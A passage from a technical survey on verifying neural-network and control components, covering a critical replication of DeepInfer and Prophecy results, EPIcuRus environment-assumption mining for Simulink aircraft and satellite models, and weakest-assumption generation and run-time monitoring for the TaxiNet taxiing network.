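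### An attempt to replicate the results

Pinconschi and colleagues ran DeepInfer on the original networks and data and reproduced the counts of violations and verdicts for the diabetes and housing networks, but not for the bank and credit networks. For the first bank network, Ahmed and colleagues list 1,072 correct predictions out of 2,116, or about half, but state an accuracy of 81%. The replication counted 1,713, which matches the stated accuracy. The original software used separate scripts for different networks, and some scripts left out a branch of the algorithm or read precomputed values from a file.

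Pinconschi and colleagues gave up on reproducing the second results table, which contains the recall and F1 scores. Among other problems, the columns for right and wrong predictions appeared to be swapped.

They then compared DeepInfer, SelfChecker and Prophecy on newly prepared data. Two members of the team, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, also helped develop Prophecy. They measured how well each tool's verdicts matched the network's mistakes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the tabular data, they report averages of 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy.

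The counts behind these averages do not add up. The first bank network made 202 mistakes on the new test set, but the counts for DeepInfer imply 648. For both DeepInfer and Prophecy, the "true positives" and "true negatives" add up exactly to the number of the network's right predictions, for every network. This would happen if the "true positives", which should be detected mistakes, were really false alarms, and the "false positives" were the detected mistakes. On that reading, the totals for the 12 bank networks are:

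| Tool and verdict | Predictions | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer: "incorrect" | 6,097 | 25% |
| DeepInfer: "correct" | 6,599 | 24% |
| Prophecy: "incorrect" or "uncertain" | 3,030 | 49% |
| Prophecy: "correct" | 9,666 | 17% |

If this is what happened, DeepInfer's verdicts on the bank data are almost useless and Prophecy's are informative, which reverses the published ranking. SelfChecker's figures have a different fault, since they imply exactly 538 mistakes for every bank network, although the actual number varies. The percentages in the table are only a rough guide, because all 12 networks share the same 1,058 customers, some of whom may have been in the networks' training data.

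DeepInfer could not process an image classifier until Pinconschi and colleagues changed it to compute its limits at an inner layer. This change removes DeepInfer's main advantage, because the limits then apply to neurons instead of named features.

### What such evidence can support

An engineer might want to use the limits before deploying a system, for example by showing that a clinic only refers patients who meet them. This would guarantee the postcondition only if the limits were sufficient for it, and DeepInfer's rule does not ensure that they are. Ahmed and colleagues do not report checking the limits with a verifier, although this would be easy for the diabetes networks, which each have fewer than 300 weights and biases. The sound preimage methods of the previous section could also compute a correct precondition for a high score directly.

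The other use is as a monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. A condition can be useful here without a proof, but the safety argument should include different figures from those Ahmed and colleagues emphasise: the error rate among accepted predictions, the error rate among all predictions, and how many correct predictions the monitor rejects. On the reading above, DeepInfer would reject nearly half of the bank predictions, and the error rate among the rest would be only about half a percentage point lower than among all predictions.

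A safety argument can combine a proof with statistics if it keeps what the proof shows separate from what the statistics show. For the diabetes network, a verifier could prove that every patient whose measurements fall within certain limits receives a score of at least 0.95, and a clinical study could measure what proportion of those patients have diabetes. If another hospital adopted the same network, the proof would still hold, but the hospital would have to measure the proportion again for its own patients.

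## Decision-tree assumptions for aircraft and satellite control software

An aircraft or satellite controller receives signals that change over time, such as throttle or rotation speed, whereas the tabular classifiers of the previous section receive a single row of numbers. Engineers often design these controllers in Simulink as diagrams of connected blocks, which they can also run as simulations. They use the term "environment assumption" for a condition on the input signals under which a component meets its requirement. An environment assumption is therefore a precondition for the whole component.

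Such assumptions matter because a component tested on its own can fail on inputs that the rest of the system would never send it. *Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autopilot for the De Havilland Beaver, a propeller aircraft. The autopilot should bring the aircraft to a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air, but it cannot do so if the pilot gives the engine too little power. The requirement therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the throttle, and the failure does not mean that the autopilot is faulty.

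### The test, learn and check loop

The tool that Gaaloul and colleagues built, EPIcuRus, looks for such assumptions as follows:

1. Use a model checker to find out whether the requirement holds for all inputs or for none. In either case there is nothing to infer.
2. Generate input signals, simulate the component on each and label the run "pass" or "fail".
3. Fit a decision tree to the labelled runs. Each path that ends in a group of purely passing runs becomes one alternative of the assumption.
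4. Use the model checker to test whether the component meets the requirement on every input that satisfies the assumption. If there is no proof, return to step 2 and generate more runs.

A model checker checks whether a property holds for a control program, as a verifier does for a neural network. EPIcuRus uses a commercial model checker called QVtrace. The training data come from simulation because it is faster than model checking. For the satellite component described below, one simulation takes 0.9 seconds and one model check takes about 21 seconds.

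A decision tree takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so EPIcuRus represents each signal by its values at one to three evenly spaced moments, called control points, and fills in the rest by interpolation. The tree compares these values with thresholds. EPIcuRus then converts each comparison into a condition over a time interval, because the model checker works on whole signals.

One path through the autopilot's tree gives the rule that the aircraft reaches its altitude in time if the pitch wheel is at 5 or more and the throttle is between 0.44 and 0.57. An engineer can compare this rule with the flight manual. The lower throttle limit matches the known need for enough power. The upper limit is more surprising, and Gaaloul and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. They do not report a proof of the rule. In an earlier study, *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for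 Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink Models* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019), QVtrace could not even translate the autopilot model.

Random tests waste effort on inputs that clearly pass or fail. EPIcuRus therefore fits a second tree to predict by how much each test meets or misses the requirement. It takes the tests closest to the boundary and changes only the most influential control points, within a narrow range around the tree's thresholds. With an hour per run, this method found an accepted assumption for 78% of the requirements, compared with 65% for uniformly random tests.

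QVtrace sometimes reports only that no violation occurs within a certain number of time steps. EPIcuRus accepts this result too, so an accepted assumption is not always proved for all time. The risk is evident in the Two Tanks model, a controller for liquid levels that supplies many of the requirements in the evaluation. Nejati and colleagues found that eight of its requirements passed a check limited to fewer than 270 steps but failed in simulations at around 500 or 1,000 steps.

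### Slanted boundaries

A decision tree is easy to read because each test concerns one input, but this also limits the shapes it can describe. Suppose a component is safe exactly when x1 + x2 is below 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The safe region is a triangle. Each path through the tree describes a box, and the largest box that fits in the triangle covers half of it. Several boxes can follow the slanted edge in steps, but n boxes cover at most n/(n + 1) of the triangle, so covering 90% requires nine boxes and covering 99% requires 99. By then the tree is no longer easy to read, although the condition it approximates is short. With three inputs and the condition x1 + x2 + x3 < 1, the best single box covers only two ninths of the region.

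Trees over neuron states, as used for the collision-avoidance network, can avoid this problem because a neuron in the first layer already tests a weighted sum of inputs. This also makes their conditions harder to read.

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) keeps the loop but replaces the decision tree with genetic programming. The search starts with 500 random formulas, which may add, subtract, multiply and divide signals. It repeatedly selects good formulas, swaps parts between them and changes some parts at random.

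The score of a formula depends on the test runs that satisfy it. If some of them fail, the score is the share that pass. If all of them pass, the score is 1 plus the share of all tests that satisfy the formula. With 300 tests, a formula satisfied by 90 passing and 10 failing runs scores 0.9, while one satisfied by 30 passing runs and no failing ones scores 1.1. The search therefore favors formulas that no failing run satisfies and, among those, the ones that the most tests satisfy.

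### Results on the Lockheed Martin benchmark

Lockheed Martin published a set of Simulink models with written requirements as a challenge for verification tools. The version used here has 11 models and 92 requirements. QVtrace could not handle 27 of them. It proved 46 for every input and found that one fails for every input, which left 18 that needed an assumption. In the 2020 study, EPIcuRus with decision trees found an accepted assumption for each of the 18 in at least some of its 50 runs. The assumptions averaged 2.4 alternatives and 5.4 comparisons, short enough for people to review.

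The 2021 study added one satellite requirement. Gaaloul and colleagues varied the number of control points, which gave 32 combinations of a requirement and a signal type, and ran each method 100 times per combination, for an hour each time. They also tried random search, which draws formulas from the same grammar without improving them. The published counts give these results:

| | Decision trees | Genetic programming | Random search |
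|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, one control point | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Successful runs, two control points | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| Successful runs, three control points | 9% | 19% | 18% |
| Combinations with at least one success | 26 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Random inputs admitted, out of 100 | 30 | 50 | 42 |

Decision trees and genetic programming each succeeded on 18 of the 19 requirements and failed on the satellite. Genetic programming does better when signals change more often. With three control points, most of the successes come from one easy requirement. On the other nine requirements, trees succeeded in 8 of 900 runs and genetic programming in 90.

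Gaaloul and colleagues call the last row of the table "informativeness". It measures support rather than coverage, which they did not report. If half of all inputs are safe, an assumption that admits 50 out of 100 inputs may already include all the safe ones.

Searching for wide conditions can also produce assumptions that are too wide. For one Two Tanks requirement, a correct assumption is that the liquid level is below 0.58 or at least 2. Genetic programming produced "at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065", and the proof failed because the first bound is 0.0055 too high. A decision tree produced "below 0.5655 or at least 2.0265", which is correct. This excludes only two narrow ranges of valid levels, though Gaaloul and colleagues describe it as much less informative. Adding a small safety margin to the bounds might have made many of the failed assumptions provable.

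### The neural network in the benchmark

One of the benchmark's models is a neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output. The 2021 study lists two requirements for it but uses neither and does not explain why. This is probably because QVtrace had failed to check them in the earlier study by Nejati and colleagues. It ran for 33 minutes on one and 14 minutes on the other, and returned "inconclusive" for both because it could not check even the first time step.

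*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) formalised four requirements for the network. Under one of them, the output must stay within 0.01 of a reference table for 200 seconds whenever the inputs match an entry. Two other model checkers did no better, giving no answer on any of the four requirements.

Learning would also have been difficult, because Nejati and colleagues searched for violations with 30 runs per requirement and found none. Without failing runs to separate from passing ones, a decision tree can only propose that every input is safe. That may be true, but nobody in these studies proved it. A tool designed for networks might have succeeded, as PREMAP did on the parking network, but these studies used general-purpose model checkers.

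### The satellite's attitude controller

ESAIL is a small satellite that LuxSpace developed for maritime services. QVtrace could not load the full control model, which has 2,817 blocks, so Gaaloul and colleagues studied the component that controls the satellite's orientation. This component still contained 19 blocks of code that QVtrace could not read, so the researchers rebuilt them from ordinary blocks and compared the outputs of the two versions on generated inputs. Any proof therefore applies to the rebuilt component, whose equivalence to the original was tested but not proved.

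The requirement is that when the satellite already points almost exactly where it should, the controller commands almost no torque around one axis. Gaaloul and colleagues worked out the necessary assumption with LuxSpace's engineers:

```
-1 ≤ 783.3·ωx - 332.6·ωy + (eight smaller terms) ≤ 1
```

Here ωx and ωy are the satellite's estimated rotation speeds around two axes, and each ranges from 0 to 0.005 in the tests. The first term can reach 3.9 and the second -1.7, while none of the others exceeds 0.2 in size. Working this out by hand exposed errors in the satellite's design documents, which the engineers corrected.

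The two large terms describe a slanted strip that contains about 43% of all pairs of speeds. The largest box inside the strip contains about 15%, so one path through a decision tree could cover only about a third of the strip.

Gaaloul and colleagues first gave genetic programming five hours per run and let it look for wide conditions. QVtrace could not prove any of the 100 resulting formulas. The ωx term appeared in the upper limit in 88 runs and in the lower limit in 59, and the ωy term in 74 and 69. Each of the smaller terms appeared in at most 17 runs. One of the formulas was:

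```
1003.4·ωx - 515.8·ωy ≥ -1   and   958.0·ωx - 452.8·ωy ≤ 1
```

The coefficients differ noticeably from the engineers', but the upper limits on ωx are close. When ωy is 0.005, both formulas allow ωx up to about 0.0034, ignoring the smaller terms. When ωy is zero, the learned limit is 0.0010 and the engineers' is 0.0013. Gaaloul and colleagues compared terms and coefficients, but the overlap between the regions the two formulas allow would have been a better measure of their similarity.

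They then restricted the search to simpler formulas and gave each run one hour. This time, 16 of 100 runs produced an assumption that QVtrace accepted. Some set separate limits on ωx and ωy, as a decision tree could, and others limited a weighted sum of the speeds. All 16 were narrower than the engineers' assumption, but the engineers considered them informative enough to be useful. Gaaloul and colleagues do not report how much narrower they were.

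QVtrace could not prove the engineers' assumption either, so that assumption is an uncertain standard of comparison. According to the 2021 paper, QVtrace did prove an assumption that includes every case where the three rotation speeds add up to at most 0.0025. In one such case, ωx is 0.0025 and the other two speeds are zero, which makes the engineers' expression 1.96, above their limit of 1. If the proof is right, the engineers' assumption excludes some safe inputs.

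### Conditions on the timing of events

Some assumptions depend on when things happen, not just on how large a signal is. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, express them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for properties of signals. One of their formulas is:

```
G[0,100] ( x ≥ 0.1  ⇒  F[0,20) ( y ≥ 0.1 ) )
```

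G means "at every moment in this interval" and F means "at some moment in this interval". The formula therefore means that whenever x is at least 0.1 during the first 100 time units, y must reach 0.1 less than 20 units later. Mohammadinejad and colleagues fitted an ordinary decision tree to the signal values at each moment, using examples that this formula separates easily. The tree grew to 179 nodes and was right half the time, no better than chance.

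Their method instead tries formula templates with blanks for the numbers, starting with the shortest. For each template, it fills the blanks with a few sets of values and calculates the margin by which each example signal satisfies or violates the resulting formula. A decision tree then uses these margins to separate good signals from bad ones, and the program converts the tree into one formula. If the formula is accurate enough, an optimiser searches for a signal that satisfies it but makes the component fail. If it finds one, the method adds it to the bad examples and repeats the process.

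The loop ends when the optimiser finds no counterexample within a fixed number of simulations, so the result is not proved. For a model of an automatic transmission, the method took 28 seconds to learn that the throttle must stay below 40.4 between times 240 and 480 to keep the engine and the vehicle within their speed limits. This formula classified 98% of the test signals correctly, but it does not limit the throttle before time 240.

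Counterexamples also cannot show that an assumption is too narrow. Mohammadinejad and colleagues built an oscillator whose output becomes too large if a second input falls below zero within three seconds of the first. The learned assumption required the second input to stay non-negative for five seconds. They suggest that the training data contained no signals with a gap of three to five seconds. Searching for failures would not have corrected this, since the missing signals are all safe. To widen the assumption, the program would also have to look for passing runs outside it.

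### Later work and learned components

The checking step remained the main obstacle. *Requirements-driven Slicing of Simulink Models Using LLMs* (2024) rejects model checking for its evaluation because Simulink models often combine continuous behaviour with nonlinear functions. It uses search-based tests instead and acknowledges that the results apply only to the cases in the test suite.

Prophecy applies a similar learn-and-check approach to learned components, but its rules concern the neurons of a single network. The 2023 work on learning-enabled autonomous systems instead computes the assumption exactly from a finite model of the system around the network.

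The first half of the EPIcuRus loop would work for a controller that contains a network, because simulation and tree learning need only inputs and results. The second half would need a checker that can analyze the network and the surrounding control code together over many time steps. A network verifier such as Marabou checks the network's response to one input at a time, while the autopilot's requirement concerns what the aircraft does over 500 seconds.

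## What an aircraft-taxiing controller requires of its perception network

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, and a controller uses the estimates to steer along the centre line. As with the autopilot in the previous section, the safety requirement concerns the aircraft's path over time, so it involves the network, the controller and the aircraft together. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and Yu leave the network out of the analysis and work out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. This gives an assumption about the network's outputs that serves as a precondition for the rest of the system.

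### The taxiing system

TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a 24-layer network that takes 360-by-200-pixel colour images, or 216,000 input values. Its two outputs are the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is its angle to that line in degrees. On 11,108 test images, the estimates were wrong by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

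The industrial partner set two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it leaves the taxiway. It must also stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction, because it would be hard to manoeuvre from a larger angle. TaxiNet's outputs always lie inside these limits, so they can never indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for failures of Boeing's system in simulated runway scenarios and retrained the network. Such a search can expose failures, but it does not give developers a general rule for telling which wrong estimates are dangerous.

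Boeing is still working on automated taxiing. Boeing (2025) describes tests at a NASA site in California in which a Cessna Caravan followed digital taxi instructions with a pilot monitoring. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the system uses machine learning and that the tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on requirements for safety-related AI. Neither account mentions TaxiNet.

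### A model with seven positions

The analysis needs a finite model of the controller and the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues use labelled transition systems, each of which has a finite set of states, including a start state, connected by labelled arrows. A trace is the sequence of labels along a path from the start state. When two such systems run in parallel, they take steps with shared labels together and all other steps independently.

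The coarsest version of the model divides the taxiway into three strips: far left, near the centre (within 2.7 metres of the line) and far right. It also divides the heading into three bands: pointing left, ahead (within about 11.7 degrees) and right. The network can therefore give nine different estimates. In each round, the network gives an estimate, the controller issues a command, and the aircraft moves to a new true position. The controller chooses its command as follows:

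| Estimated strip | Pointing left | Pointing ahead | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Near the centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Far right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The aircraft starts near the centre, pointing ahead. The next table shows how each command changes its true position. "Fails" means the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

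| True position | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right | Harmless estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, ahead | far left, left | no change | far right, right | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, left | fails | far left, left | centre, ahead | 6 of 9 |
| Centre, right | centre, ahead | far right, right | fails | 6 of 9 |
| Far left, ahead | fails | no change | centre, right | 6 of 9 |
| Far right, ahead | centre, left | no change | fails | 6 of 9 |
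| Far left, left | fails | fails | far left, ahead | 3 of 9 |
| Far right, right | far right, ahead | fails | fails | 3 of 9 |

The last column follows from the first table, where each command corresponds to exactly three estimates. The table has seven rows because two of the nine combinations never occur. An aircraft at the far left can only turn to point right from straight ahead, and that turn also moves it into the centre strip, so it is never at the far left pointing right. Likewise, it is never at the far right pointing left.

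### Deriving the assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues first check the model with perfect estimates. A failure at this stage would be the fault of the controller or the aircraft model, and no network could repair it. They find none. They then let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and compute the assumption in five steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft with a transition system that enters an error state when the aircraft breaks a safety requirement. (Here the aircraft model already contains such a state.) Hide all labels outside the chosen interface, such as the controller's commands.
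2. Propagate errors backwards. If a state can reach the error state through hidden steps or changes of true position alone, treat it as an error too, because the network cannot prevent those steps. Do not go back past an estimate, because the network could have given a different one.
3. Make the result deterministic. Once some labels are hidden, the same trace may lead to several states. Merge these into one set, and treat the whole set as an error if any state in it is one.
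4. Add an extra state from which everything is allowed, and send to it every trace that the controller and aircraft can never produce. The assumption has no need to restrict such traces.
5. Remove the error state and every arrow that leads to it. The traces that remain are the ones the assumption allows.

Suppose the aircraft is at the far right of the taxiway, pointing right, but the network's estimate is "near the centre, pointing ahead". The controller commands the aircraft to go straight, and it leaves the taxiway. Step 2 moves the error back over the hidden command to the state just after the estimate. Step 5 then removes the arrow for that estimate, so the assumption excludes that estimate at this point.

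For three strips, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, while the assumption over estimates has seven. These correspond to the seven rows of the table, so the assumption is short enough for an engineer to review line by line. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried narrower strips, always with three headings:

| Strips | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time |
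|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

In every case, the assumption's size is two less than three times the number of strips, which again matches the number of positions the aircraft can reach. The model grows much faster, and going from 51 strips to 101 multiplies the time by 28. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that if there were too many estimates, those that the controller treats alike could be grouped. In the three-strip model, this would reduce nine estimates to three.

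In the worst case, step 3 takes exponential time, because a system with n states has 2^n possible sets of states. The taxiing model avoids this because every command has exactly one outcome. In a model with wind or a slippery surface, a command would have several possible outcomes, and the number of sets could grow.

### What "weakest" means

The assumption that uses both true positions and estimates is the weakest one, meaning that a camera and network satisfy it if and only if the complete system is safe. Like Dijkstra's weakest precondition, it excludes everything that leads to a failure and nothing else, but it applies to whole sequences of events instead of single inputs.

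The method comes from work on ordinary software. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer presented a tool with three possible results: the component is safe in every environment, in no environment, or in exactly the environments that satisfy a generated assumption. They describe the third case as a game in which the component tries to reach the error state and the environment tries to prevent this. The assumption contains all the environment's winning strategies.

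Their main example was the control software of an experimental Mars rover at NASA. The developers suspected that one component might read a shared variable too early, but they could not produce a run in which this happened. The tool generated a seven-state assumption from a model with 524 states. This assumption required the rest of the software to acquire a lock before reading the variable and to keep the lock until it had cleared the variable. The design of the main coordinating component satisfied the assumption, which gave the developers more confidence in the software.

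The taxiing study changes the original algorithm, which propagated errors only over hidden steps, to propagate them over changes of true position as well. The aircraft changes its position and the network can only observe it, so an assumption that kept the system safe by preventing the network from observing a position would be meaningless. The new version can also leave some of the shared labels out of the assumption, which matters when the true position is unavailable.

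### Wrong estimates that do no harm

The assumption describes sequences, but developers usually test a network on individual images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore extract local specifications, which list the acceptable estimates for each true position. For each state of the assumption with arrows to the error state, a second algorithm collects the estimates on those arrows. All other estimates are acceptable for the true position that leads to that state.

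Take an aircraft that is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.7 degrees to the right. It must turn left at once, and three estimates produce that command:

- far right, pointing right, which is correct
- near the centre, pointing right, which has the wrong strip
- far right, pointing ahead, which has the wrong heading

The other six estimates lead to a failure. One of them, "far right, pointing left", places the aircraft in the correct strip, but the controller would go straight because the estimate has the aircraft already returning to the line.

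The size of an error therefore matters less than the command it produces. If the aircraft is 7.9 metres to the right at an angle of 20 degrees, an estimate of 2.6 metres to the left at 20 degrees is wrong by 10.5 metres but acceptable. If the aircraft is 2.8 metres to the right at 12 degrees, an estimate of 2.6 metres to the right at 11 degrees is almost correct but forbidden, because both numbers fall on the wrong side of a boundary. The usual measure of accuracy, average error in metres, does not distinguish these cases.

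Of the 63 combinations of the seven positions and the network's possible estimates, 39 are harmless. Requiring every estimate to be correct would allow only seven. When the aircraft is near the centre and pointing ahead, any estimate is acceptable because the controller can still recover from one wrong turn. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training networks to give harmless estimates, not just correct ones, but did not test whether this helps. Their industrial partner already uses the specifications to work out requirements for the network.

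Such requirements are uncommon. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of assumptions in research on cyber-physical systems, finds that few safety guarantees rest on explicit assumptions about perception. Many analyses seem to assume that sensing is accurate.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that meets all the local specifications also satisfies the weakest assumption. The reverse is not true. For example, a network that always outputs "near the centre, pointing ahead", whatever the camera shows, breaks the local specification for the far right. It still satisfies the weakest assumption, because the controller always goes straight and the model aircraft, which starts on the line, never leaves it.

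### Estimates without true positions

During operation, the system does not know the aircraft's true position, which is why it needs TaxiNet. Unless another sensor provides that position, a run-time monitor has to rely on an assumption that involves only the estimates.

Removing labels from the interface can only make the weakest assumption stricter. If the interface includes the aircraft's true position, an estimate can be acceptable at one position and unacceptable at another. Without the true position, a sequence of estimates is acceptable only if it is safe at every position the aircraft might be in.

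In some systems no sequence passes this test. Suppose the aircraft could start either at the far left pointing left or at the far right pointing right. It must turn right in the first case and left in the second. A network that recognised the position would keep the aircraft safe, so an assumption that includes true positions exists. If the assumption includes only estimates, step 3 merges the two starting positions into one set. Each of the nine estimates leads to a failure from at least one of them, so the algorithm removes all nine and the assumption is empty. *Automated Compositional Verification* (Păsăreanu, 2012) mentions the same possibility, that the weakest assumption "could be false".

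The actual model has a single starting position, so its assumption over estimates is not empty. It is still too strict for testing the network on its own. If engineers played TaxiNet a recording in which a pilot taxis along the left side, pointing ahead, a perfect network would output "far left, pointing ahead" in every round. Given these estimates from the model's starting position, the controller would turn right twice in a row, and the second turn would cause a failure. The network would therefore violate the assumption without making a mistake, because the controller's commands do not change the recorded images. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose testing networks on simulated image sequences, but for this assumption those sequences would have to come from runs in which the controller was steering.

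A smaller interface can also be an advantage. Gheorghiu, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu's *Refining Interface Alphabets for Compositional Verification* studies two programs that ask a server for exclusive use of a resource. The assumption about the server had eight states when the interface included all eight shared actions, but only three when it included just the four actions for granting and cancelling a reservation. The smaller assumption was still enough for the proof. Removing the second program's cancellation from the interface caused a false alarm. The server had granted the resource to the second program, which cancelled before the server granted it to the first, but without the cancellation both programs appeared to hold the resource at once. The paper's method starts with a small interface and adds actions when a counterexample turns out to be false.

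For the taxiing system, the missing information is the true position, so adding it back would require another sensor.

### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

The run-time monitor follows the seven-state assumption as the estimates arrive, and it aborts when an estimate has no matching arrow. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a probabilistic model checker, PRISM, to confirm that the model aircraft never breaks either safety requirement with this monitor in place. They then calculated the probability that the monitor would abort, using error rates measured on the 11,108 images. This probability tends to 1 as the number of rounds grows, but it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

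The abort probability's limit of 1 is not very informative by itself, because almost any network that can make a dangerous sequence of mistakes will have the same limit. If the chance of an abort is at least 1% in every stretch of ten rounds, whatever happened before, then the chance of completing 1,000 such stretches without an abort is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The useful figure is the probability of an abort during a taxi run of normal length.

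Păsăreanu and colleagues present the calculation as a measure of how permissive the monitor is. In this model the monitor is not too strict, although Păsăreanu says in a 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, that it is safe but prevents the system from operating. The estimates determine the commands, which determine the aircraft's position because it has one starting point and each command has one outcome. The seven-state assumption therefore tracks the true position exactly, even though position is not part of its interface, and aborts only when the next command would cause a failure.

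The probability of an abort therefore equals the probability that the model aircraft would fail without the monitor. The calculation shows that TaxiNet's measured errors are too frequent for this controller over long periods. Widening the assumption would not help, because it would add only unsafe sequences. The engineers would need a better network, a controller that tolerates more errors, or a second source of position data.

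The monitor would become too strict if the aircraft's movements were less predictable. After a gust of wind, it would have to allow for several possible positions and forbid every estimate that was dangerous in any of them. The present monitor does not allow for gusts, so it would continue from a position the aircraft was no longer in.

### From the model to the aircraft

The guarantee is exact for the model, but the model represents an aircraft only crudely. With three strips, changing strips moves the aircraft more than five metres sideways in a single round. At heading angles between 12 and 35 degrees, a real aircraft would have to taxi about 9 to 26 metres to move that far sideways.

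The simplification can be too optimistic as well as too cautious. In the model, an aircraft at the far right pointing right is always safe if it turns left. A real aircraft 7.9 metres from the line and pointing 34 degrees outwards would leave the taxiway after rolling about 20 centimetres, before it could turn. To apply the result to a real aircraft, engineers would have to show that the model includes every movement the aircraft can make, but it leaves some out. Narrower strips reduce the problem, but the experiments still use three broad bands for the heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to models with continuous motion, which would address the problem more directly.

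The network that always reports "near the centre, pointing ahead" is safe only because nothing in the model can push the aircraft off its line. On a real taxiway, a slight slope or crosswind would eventually carry the aircraft over the edge. The local specifications are the better requirement for developers because they call for an acceptable estimate at every position in the table, including those the model aircraft would reach only after a mistake.

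Even with a better aircraft model, someone would still have to show that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal proof of this infeasible. In the rover software, a model checker could compare the other component with the assumption because that component was also a finite model. Here the other component includes everything that affects the image. A proof of the specification for the far right would have to cover every image the camera could take from there, with any lighting, weather, skid marks or camera fault. Nobody has a formula for that set of images, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that the same position can produce quite different estimates in bright and dark scenes.

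## When the taxiing network meets its requirement

The assumption behind the taxiing controller restricts which estimates TaxiNet may give at each position. Researchers have tried two ways to find out when TaxiNet stays within such limits. Some look for neuron states that accompany accurate estimates. Others measure how often the network is wrong and calculate how its errors affect the aircraft.

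### Neuron patterns for accurate estimates

In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to TaxiNet, using 13,885 images and the ideal outputs for each. Their industrial partner counted an estimate as correct if it was within 1 metre of the true distance from the centre line and within 5 degrees of the true heading. As with the collision-avoidance network, they used decision trees to learn which on/off patterns go with correct and incorrect estimates. The trees produced 396 patterns for correct estimates and 418 for incorrect ones, each with a support of at least ten images.

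One pattern requires five neurons in a layer of 100 to be off. It has a support of 1,792 images, 13% of the total, and the distance estimate is within 1 metre of the truth on all of them.

To find out what the pattern responds to, Kadron and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, which highlights the pixels that most influence chosen neurons. On one image, it highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, which domain experts expected the network to use. The same method highlighted most of the image when they applied it directly to the network's distance output.

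A heat map of one image may reflect peculiarities of that image, so Kadron and colleagues also averaged the maps over runs of consecutive images that satisfied the same pattern. The runs had to be fairly short because the line moves through the picture as the aircraft taxis. An average over 236 images highlighted almost nothing, while averages over shorter runs again highlighted the gap between the nose and the line. For a pattern associated with wrong distance estimates, one run highlighted a blue line that had probably caused the errors. Another run highlighted nothing, perhaps because the scene contained no feature the network could use.

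These maps make the patterns easier to interpret than a list of neurons, but they show only where the influential pixels are. The network could use the right part of the image and still estimate the distance incorrectly.

### Proofs on a smaller network

Kadron and colleagues could not prove any of TaxiNet's patterns because Marabou could not handle the network's combination of convolutional layers and ELU neurons, whose output follows a curve when their summed input is negative. They instead tested the patterns on 2,777 other images. The patterns for correct estimates had very good precision, and those for incorrect estimates had a precision above 70%.

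For formal proofs they used TinyNet, a network for the same task that shrinks each image to 16 by 8 brightness values and has only 32 hidden neurons, all ReLU. They took a run of consecutive images that satisfied a pattern and recorded the smallest and largest value of each pixel. Marabou then checked whether every input within these ranges that satisfied the pattern led to a distance estimate of at most 10 metres. It proved this for 33 of the 111 runs with at least five images. The longest run it could prove contained 17 images.

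Some of these proofs did not need the pattern as a condition, because the pixel ranges were enough. Kadron and colleagues argue that the patterns still helped to select suitable images, because random sequences that merely had safe outputs yielded no proofs. This comparison is hard to interpret, because the images in a random sequence may have differed more from each other. That would widen their pixel ranges and make a proof harder, whether or not the images shared a pattern.

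The proved property is also weak. It limits the network's estimate, not the aircraft's position, and a network that always reported a distance of zero would satisfy it. As with the handwritten digits, the network's answers could not be proved correct. A counterexample is an image, similar to real ones, on which the network's estimate exceeds 10 metres, and it does not show that an aircraft would leave the runway.

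### Rules for features that people can name

Feature-guided analysis connects neurons to features an engineer can see in an image. People label images with features such as "shadow present" or "aircraft left of the line", and a decision tree learns which neuron values go with each feature. The postcondition of the resulting rule is therefore about the image rather than about the network's output.

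Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, reprint the results of the original TaxiNet study, which used 450 labelled images. The rules have 3.5 conditions on average. Precision and recall have the same meaning as for the digit rules, with the feature as the postcondition. On the test images, the results include:

| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
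| Centre line present | 93% | 100% |
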